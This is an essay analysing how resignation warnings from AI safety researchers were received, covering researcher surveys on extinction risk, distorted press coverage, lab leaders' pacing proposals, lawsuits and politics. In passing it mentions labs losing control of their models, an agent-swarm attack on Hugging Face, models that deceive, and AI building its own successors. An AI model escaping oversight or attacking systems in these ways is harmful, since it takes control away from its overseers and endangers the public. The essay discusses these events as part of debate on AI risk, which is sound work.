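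Individuals who stayed have been blunter. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon from inside Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Christiano, of OpenAI's foundation, gave the warning that Robinson later quoted, which Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

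Critics can accuse these people of promoting their employers, who still pay most of them, but not of waiting until they had left to speak. The reverse is true of those who left, so agreement between the two groups is stronger evidence than either group's word alone. Both groups may still share the industry's assumptions, and checking that requires asking people who work outside it.

### What other AI researchers think

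In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. They believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey included an open question about what worried them most about AI.

Only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent thought the benefits were greater or the two balanced, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. By this measure, the researchers who left are far from typical.

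The researchers report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from only about 4 percent of the people invited. The question about respondents' single greatest worry also leaves out their lesser ones. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of human extinction might still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

That 5 percent is the usual answer when someone asks AI researchers for a probability. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. On one version of the question, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for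 the same version as 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers, and the leavers who fear extinction probably resemble that minority.

Critics object that the survey's questions suggest the idea of extinction to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people invited and declined after reading the questions. If others did the same, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings gave medians between 5 and 10 percent and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The completion rate is good evidence against the charge that people dropped out halfway, but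 it does not cover people who, like Dietterich, never began.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on a group's answers. Before the public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the same question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers think this is partly because people who attend a talk on AI risk are unusually worried about it. People who resign from a safety team in protest are self-selected both by joining the team and by leaving it.

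Neither large survey included a question about whether anyone is ready, and both took place before the labs lost control of their models in 2026. A newer survey suggests that opinion may have moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because a person can believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still want it to arrive more slowly. But if researchers outside the labs have become more worried after watching the public failures, the leavers' warnings have some independent support.

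## How the warnings were received

Most people who heard these warnings probably got them from news reports, which were much shorter than the originals. Brundage's post shows how the shortening changed the meaning. In a passage of only a few sentences, he wrote that neither the labs nor the world was ready, then added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this and that being on track to be ready was a separate question.

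### One paragraph in ten reports

The Verge's *Departing OpenAI leader says no company is ready for AGI* (2024) kept the scope of Miles Brundage's claim in its headline and quoted both of his qualifications near the top. It left out only his remark that the remaining gaps would occupy him for the rest of his career. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* and Obsolete also quoted that remark.

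Futurism's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits, Saying the Company Isn’t ready*, presented the claim as a criticism of OpenAI alone. Al-Sibai's article quoted Brundage's full verdict, which covered every lab, but left out his remark about being on track. Brundage had also said he expected OpenAI's leaders to agree with him, whereas Al-Sibai wrote only that he had shared his outlook with them. Readers could easily have thought that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his advice.

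A CNBC story that NBC DFW ran as *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* quoted the verdict without either qualification. heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* and The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* did the same, and both added complaints that Brundage had not made. heise online reported that he was mainly objecting to OpenAI's pursuit of profit, but he had written that companies tend to neglect safety and that this was "not a comment specifically about OpenAI". The Decoder reported that he had serious concerns about the closure of his team, but his post only explains where its members would go.

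Quartz reported the claim that the labs are not ready for AGI but left out the claim that the world is not ready either. Rafieyan's Business Insider story, *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, mentioned neither claim.

| Report | Whom it described as unready | Leaders would agree | Being on track is a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | Every lab and the world | Included | Included |
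| ITPro | Every lab and the world | Included | Included |
| Obsolete | Every lab and the world | Included | Included |
| Meyer, for Fortune | Every lab and the world | Included | Left out |
| Al-Sibai, for Futurism | OpenAI in the headline, everyone in the text | Changed | Left out |
| NBC DFW, from CNBC | Every lab and the world | Left out | Left out |
| heise online | Every lab and the world | Left out | Left out |
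| The Decoder | Every lab and the world | Left out | Left out |
| Quartz | Every lab | Left out | Left out |
| Rafieyan, for Business Insider | Nobody | Left out | Left out |

Seven of these ten reports, which are not a random sample, left out the remark about being on track. Without it, a statement about October 2024 reads like a prediction that people will still be unprepared when AGI arrives.

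Some reports also got Brundage's job wrong. Al-Sibai called him a "czar" in charge of making sure that OpenAI and the world were prepared. His verdict would then have been an admission of failure, but he only advised the people who made the decisions. heise online described his team as an "advisory board". Rafieyan reported that he had referred to a feeling inside OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs", but Brundage had mentioned that belief in order to disagree with it. In the farewell message that Obsolete reproduced, he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the cost of raising concerns.

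Coxon's resignation went through a similar change two years later. In its headline on an Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Fortune said he quit over what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". He had spent those three years at two labs, with very little of the time at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic only in July 2026, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that cites the Daily Caller. Critics were right to point out how short his time there was, which weakens his account of Anthropic's culture but not that of Hubinger, who confirmed it.

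### Adler and DeepSeek

Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 but announced it on a Monday in January 2025, as news about DeepSeek was sending share prices down. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* speculated that readers might not notice another resignation because DeepSeek was dominating the news, but other outlets, including Fortune, did cover Adler's post.

The coincidence had a clearer effect on how BGR explained Adler's warning. Adler wrote that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up. He named no company, but BGR suggested that he meant DeepSeek and discussed what reckless people might do with its freely available model. His argument applied just as well to American labs racing one another. BGR's headline used his fear about the pace of AI, while his more specific claim, that no lab had a solution to alignment, appeared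 much later in the article.

### The companies agreed

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders responded politely to departing researchers but said little about whether the researchers were right. After Leike resigned, Altman wrote that he was sad to see him go and that OpenAI had more work to do, according to NBC DFW. Brockman then posted a joint statement in which he and Altman said that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities "so that the world can better prepare for it". They evidently thought the world still needed to prepare, but they presented OpenAI as helping it do so.

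By September 2026 lab leaders were agreeing with the warnings much more openly. Pachocki had called the world unprepared the day before Coxon resigned, and responded to the resignation by calling for "extreme caution", as paddo records. Altman's tone changed within about a fortnight. In an interview the week before Coxon's post, he attributed some of the public's unease to the industry's failure to explain AI's benefits, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Shortly after the post, he told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and hoped that rivals would do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

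Anthropic first responded with a statement to CBS about the strength of its safeguards. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
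2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also explained why extra time would help, a question Adler had left open. He thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, that time would help the labs more now than it would have when Brundage left.

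Altman backed Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman accepted that the change would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). On 15 September he added that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing is not the same as stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

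There is little evidence that Coxon prompted all this, even though his post came first. Amodei had signed the employees' letter on pacing in July. In the essay he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. Coxon had raised the same two concerns, so both men may have been reacting independently to the same events that summer. The post could still have affected when and how bluntly Amodei and Altman spoke.

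Their agreement also had limits. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and neither he nor Altman said that his own company was unfit to continue. paddo is too harsh in concluding that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite, and that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Letting outsiders watch a lab's daily work is a real concession, and Coxon himself was hopeful about pacing agreements between American labs and mentioned a ban only in connection with a global race. Coxon and Amodei differ more over who should decide. Coxon objected to a private company launching humanity into the "endgame", whereas Amodei's first step lets Anthropic set its own pace while evaluators watch.

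A joint slowdown also has a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wanted the American government to grant a waiver, but Constantin notes that Europe has no equivalent authority that could do so. Customers sued within a week of the essay. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown, making subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Whatever the court decides, cautious executives now have a reason to say less about slowing down, and those who are reluctant to slow down can use the lawsuit as an excuse.

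### Colleagues: leave or stay?

When Brundage resigned, Obsolete reported many good wishes from people in AI who seldom agree. Coxon's colleagues responded to what he had said. Besides Hubinger and Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts with similar warnings.

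If the warnings are correct, people who work on safety have to decide whether to stay at their companies. Yoshua Bengio answered on 8 October 2026 with a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two years earlier, Brundage had advised nearly the opposite, encouraging people to work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security.

A reader of Obsolete's article on Brundage illustrated the case for staying with the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the 2010 oil-rig explosion that killed eleven people. The reader, who had co-written an account of the disaster, thought BP had cut its organisation so far in the name of efficiency that nobody remained who could say no or alert senior managers to the danger. Something similar could happen at a lab. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff had tested the model and reported what they found. If the most careful of them had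 resigned in August, the model might have gone on sale in October.

Employees can prevent a disaster only if managers listen to them. Robinson spent years on OpenAI's safety team and still concluded that the culture was broken. A respected safety team can also make a reckless company look responsible. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked at the company. Many people who might have changed OpenAI from within had therefore already left, for whatever reasons.

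Whether a safety researcher should stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who runs the tests that can stop a launch would be hard to replace from outside, while a policy adviser whose advice is not acted on loses little by leaving. Amodei's embedded evaluators would offer a third option. Engels, who went from Google DeepMind to METR, could in principle inspect a lab's work without depending on it for his salary.

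In November many people in the field criticised Anthropic itself. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 18 November). According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Their newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

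The charge resembles Coxon's, but the signatories had less in common than the wording suggests. They included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and so presumably had different objections to Anthropic. Max Tegmark also signed, although the institute he chairs had given Anthropic its highest overall grade in July. Signing was consistent with that grade, which was only a C+. But people who read only the statement could easily conclude that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, whereas the institute graded it above them.

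### Politicians and the public

Politicians also responded to Coxon within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no such immediate bipartisan response to earlier warnings. In the summer of 2024, four Democratic senators and one independent sent Altman questions about safety at OpenAI, but no Republican joined them, and CNBC did not connect their letter to any one resignation.

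Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Huamani. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month, Reason reported in November. Coxon's warning supported Sanders's case, but he had already been working on the bill. In the same week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, though Huamani's report does not suggest that he was responding to the resignation.

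The US government was instead pushing for lighter regulation of AI. The week before Coxon's post, Trump administration officials won every G20 member's support for guidelines that favour it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

Some journalists doubted that the public could do much with the warning. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon did not tell people what to do about it. The objection is fair if Coxon was writing for everyone, but in his closing appeal he asked researchers at the labs to consider calling "for different conditions". Others raised the familiar suspicion that such warnings help to sell AI, among them Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

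The polls that Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby. These results show that AI companies had become unpopular over electricity costs, but not how many people thought the world was unprepared for AGI or whether Coxon changed anyone's mind.

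### Why Coxon's post spread so far

Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and stood at 169 million on 13 September, about 28 times Leike's figure. Huamani wrote that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but view counts don't measure the number of people reached, since one user can see a post several times. The rest of the thread drew far fewer views. The third post, where Coxon described what the people building AI believe, had 24.1 million in the copy that Zeteo displayed.

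Leike's and Coxon's warnings were quite different, although Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and paddo describes the two as the "same warning". Leike complained that OpenAI put products before safety, while Coxon accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives and added that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's warning is more alarming to people who don't work at OpenAI. Alarming language does not guarantee a wide audience, though, because Sharma had written that the whole world was in peril and reached far fewer people.

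The summer's incidents are a more convincing explanation. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes Forlini's suggestion that the attack on Hugging Face had given people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Sharma had no such example in February. The employees' letter of 28 July came out before the public knew how serious the attacks were, which may be why it drew less attention despite having more than a thousand signatures.

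paddo gives the credit to the serving staff who agreed with Coxon. A resignation is one person's claim, he argues, but it becomes a disclosure when the company's own head of alignment confirms it. The timing allows for this, because The Next Web was already reporting Hubinger's reply on the morning of 9 September, while the post was still spreading. But the influence could also have run the other way. Hubinger may have felt that he had to reply because so many people were reading the post.

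Coxon also had help with publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and he gave interviews to other news organisations the same day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Such preparation helps explain why Coxon's warning reached people who had never heard of Leike, though it does not make the warning less sincere.

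The public was probably also more willing to listen. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were hardly a political issue when Leike resigned, and that polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. By September, AI was a central issue in the midterm elections, partly because of electricity bills and jobs.

The planned share listings are the weakest of the proposed explanations. Garfinkle predicted that they would keep public fears about AI in the news, but that does not explain why people shared the post. The listings are more useful for showing how the companies reacted. Within a week, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, pointed out that this could leave more room for a listing by Anthropic, the company Coxon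 had just left.

Chance may explain much of the remaining difference in attention. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so they repeat it and make it seem more plausible still. Which accounts share a post first can be enough to start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.
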